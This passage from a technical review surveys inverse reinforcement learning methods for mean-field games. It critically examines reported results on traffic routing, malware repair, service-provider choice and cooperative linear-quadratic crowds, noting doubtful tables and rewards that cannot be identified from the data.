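| Left–right | 0.62 | 0.71 | 0.57 |

MF-AIRL was the most accurate method on every model, but by a wide margin only in the investment model. In the left–right model, even the best of the three methods earned only −1.70, while the expert earned −0.64. The test was also easier than a real prediction, because Chen and colleagues used the true reward to compute the crowd in the changed environment, and the learned reward only had to produce a good response to that crowd. An observer who wants to know how a new road will affect traffic has to predict the crowd as well.

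They also varied the noise in the demonstrations. MFIRL was slightly more accurate when there was none, and MF-AIRL was more accurate at a tenth of the usual level. The second result is doubtful because the five policy deviations given for MF-AIRL at that noise level, and their spreads across runs, agree to two decimals with those for MFIRL in the first table above. The MFIRL numbers are for noise-free demonstrations and changed transition rules. The match is very unlikely to be a coincidence, so one set of numbers is probably in the wrong place.

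### Crowds that have settled down

Anahtarci and colleagues study crowds whose distribution no longer changes. Individual drivers still move between light and heavy traffic, but the share of drivers in each stays the same. Their method selects the most random policy that keeps the observed distribution $\mu_E$ constant and matches the recorded average features. They prove this is equivalent to choosing the reward that makes the recorded actions most probable, with the crowd held at $\mu_E$.

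The reward doesn't have to be a weighted sum of a few hand-picked features. It has the form

$$r(z) = \lambda(x) + \sum_i \alpha_i\, e^{-\lVert z - z_i \rVert^2 / 2\sigma^2},$$

where z combines the state x, the action and the mean field. Each term is large when z is close to a reference point $z_i$, and the method learns the weights α and the state terms λ. The exponential function that measures closeness is called a kernel. Anahtarci and colleagues prove that gradient ascent with small enough steps drives the gradient to zero, and that any point with zero gradient solves the problem. The observer has to know the transition probabilities, the crowd's distribution and the average features. For crowds that change over a fixed period, the equivalence with maximum likelihood fails, because it would match the features only in total and not at each time step. They give a different gradient method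 for that case.

The test has four levels of congestion and two routes. The expert drivers usually take the main road in light traffic and the alternative in heavy traffic. The comparison method uses a reward that adds three terms, one each for the congestion level, the route and the mean field. The table shows how often drivers take the main road, in percent.

| Congestion | Expert | Additive reward | Kernel reward |
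|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 85 | 73 | 85 |
| Light to medium | 70 | 67 | 70 |
| Medium to heavy | 45 | 58 | 45 |
| Heavy | 20 | 48 | 20 |

The overall policy error was 0.10 percent with the kernel reward and 11.60 percent with the additive one. But with the published transition probabilities, an additive reward can fit the expert almost exactly. It gives 1.44 for taking the main road and 0, −4.0, −7.0 and −9.3 for the four levels of congestion, so the search for the additive reward evidently stopped too early. Anahtarci and colleagues argue that an additive reward cannot represent drivers who change their preferred route, because it ranks the two routes the same way at every level of congestion. But drivers also care about where a route leads, and the alternative route is the better way out of heavy traffic, so their preference can change even though the reward's ranking does not.

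Two different rewards can therefore explain the same driving behaviour. Either the drivers' taste in routes changes with the traffic, or they always prefer the main road but dislike congestion enough to leave it. The two rewards would give different predictions if, for instance, the alternative route no longer helped drivers avoid heavy traffic.

The kernel reward's small error is not surprising either, because the reward has a reference point for every combination of congestion level and route, which is enough to fit any policy. There was no true reward to compare it with. The expert's behaviour is not quite an equilibrium, because the stated distribution has 5 percent of drivers in heavy traffic, and the transition probabilities would raise this to 7.9 percent one step later.

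### Long-run averages

*Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (Alkır, Saldı and colleagues, 2026) drops the discount factor and assumes that agents maximise their average reward per step over an unlimited time. This suits systems that run continuously. However, the usual calculation of values converges because each repetition shrinks the remaining error by the discount factor, and that property is lost without discounting.

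Their kernel method restores convergence if every action leaves some minimum chance of reaching certain states. It subtracts these minimum chances from the transition probabilities, and the total that remains works like a discount factor, so gradient ascent again drives the gradient to zero. In one of their tests, each of the four states has a probability of at least 0.05 of coming next, whatever the agent does. Subtracting 0.05 for each state leaves 0.8. When rewards are weighted sums of features, the problem is convex and the subtraction isn't needed.

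They tested the weighted-sum version on a malware model with ten levels of severity x, from 0 to 0.9. Repairing a computer resets its severity to 0, and leaving it alone makes it stay the same or get worse. The reward is

$$r = \theta_1 x + \theta_2\, x\, \bar x + \theta_3 a,$$

where $\bar x$ is the average severity in the population and a is 1 for a repair. The true weights are −0.1, −1 and −0.4. In equilibrium, owners repair their computers from severity 0.5 upwards. The recovered policy repairs 11 percent of the time at 0.4, 86 percent at 0.5 and at least 98 percent above that, so its largest error is 0.136.

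Alkır and colleagues compare only the policies. The weights themselves are not recoverable from this recording, because the average severity is always 0.317. The second feature is then just 0.317 times the first, and behaviour depends only on

$$\theta_1 + 0.317\,\theta_2 = -0.417.$$

Owners who do not care about the rest of the population, with $\theta_1 = -0.417$ and $\theta_2 = 0$, would behave the same way. If an attack doubled the average severity, each unit of a computer's own severity would reduce the true reward by 0.73 but would still reduce the alternative reward by 0.42.

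Their second test applies the kernel version to consumers choosing between two service providers. In equilibrium, 70 percent use the first provider, and the only consumers who switch are those who use the second but prefer the first. The recovered policy was wrong by at most 0.065, and the absolute errors in the predicted shares of consumers in the four states added up to 0.008.

In this equilibrium, the first provider's service is worth 0.115 more per step than the second's, apart from individual preferences and switching costs. Of this, 0.05 is a fixed advantage and 0.065 comes from its larger market share. Here too, an observer who sees only this equilibrium cannot separate the two. If the market shares were reversed, the second provider's service would be worth 0.015 more, but an observer who had attributed the whole difference to a fixed advantage would still expect the first's to be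 worth 0.115 more.

### Crowds that cooperate

For some crowds, such as a fleet of robots with one owner, a social optimum is the right assumption. Cao and colleagues infer costs for this case when the dynamics are linear and the costs quadratic. With a single state variable, agent i's cost is the integral over time of

$$Q\,(x_i - \Gamma \bar x)^2 + R\,u_i^2,$$

where $\bar x$ is the crowd's average state and Γ determines how closely agents should follow it. The agents minimise the sum of everyone's costs, and the resulting rule is $u_i = -K x_i - \bar K \bar x$. The random disturbances can grow with an agent's state and input. The weights Q and R may also be negative. For example, a problem with a negative effort weight can still have a sensible solution if acting creates enough noise to discourage large inputs.

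The observer estimates K and $\bar K$ from the recording by least squares and fixes R. The algorithm's first loop then adjusts Q until it implies the estimated K, and its second loop adjusts the weight on the crowd's average until it implies the estimated $\bar K$. Cao and colleagues prove that both loops converge and that the rule at every iteration keeps the system stable. They also give a version that uses measured trajectories instead of the equations of motion.

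As with Martirosyan and Cao's discrete-time algorithm, the first loop can fail if Q starts above its final value, and the observer does not know that value. Convergence can also be slow. Suppose $\dot x_i = u_i$ without noise, the observed rule is $u_i = -2x_i + \bar x$, and R is fixed at 1. The correct Q is 4, but starting from Q = 1, the first loop reaches 1.56 after one step and only about 3.85 after a hundred. In this case, the equations of the social optimum give Q directly as $RK^2$.

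Cao and colleagues show that the recovered weights need not be unique. Doubling R doubles Q, and in the example Γ can be either 1/2 or 3/2 because the sum of everyone's costs is the same for both. An observer who assumed the same agents were selfish would infer a Γ of 3/4.
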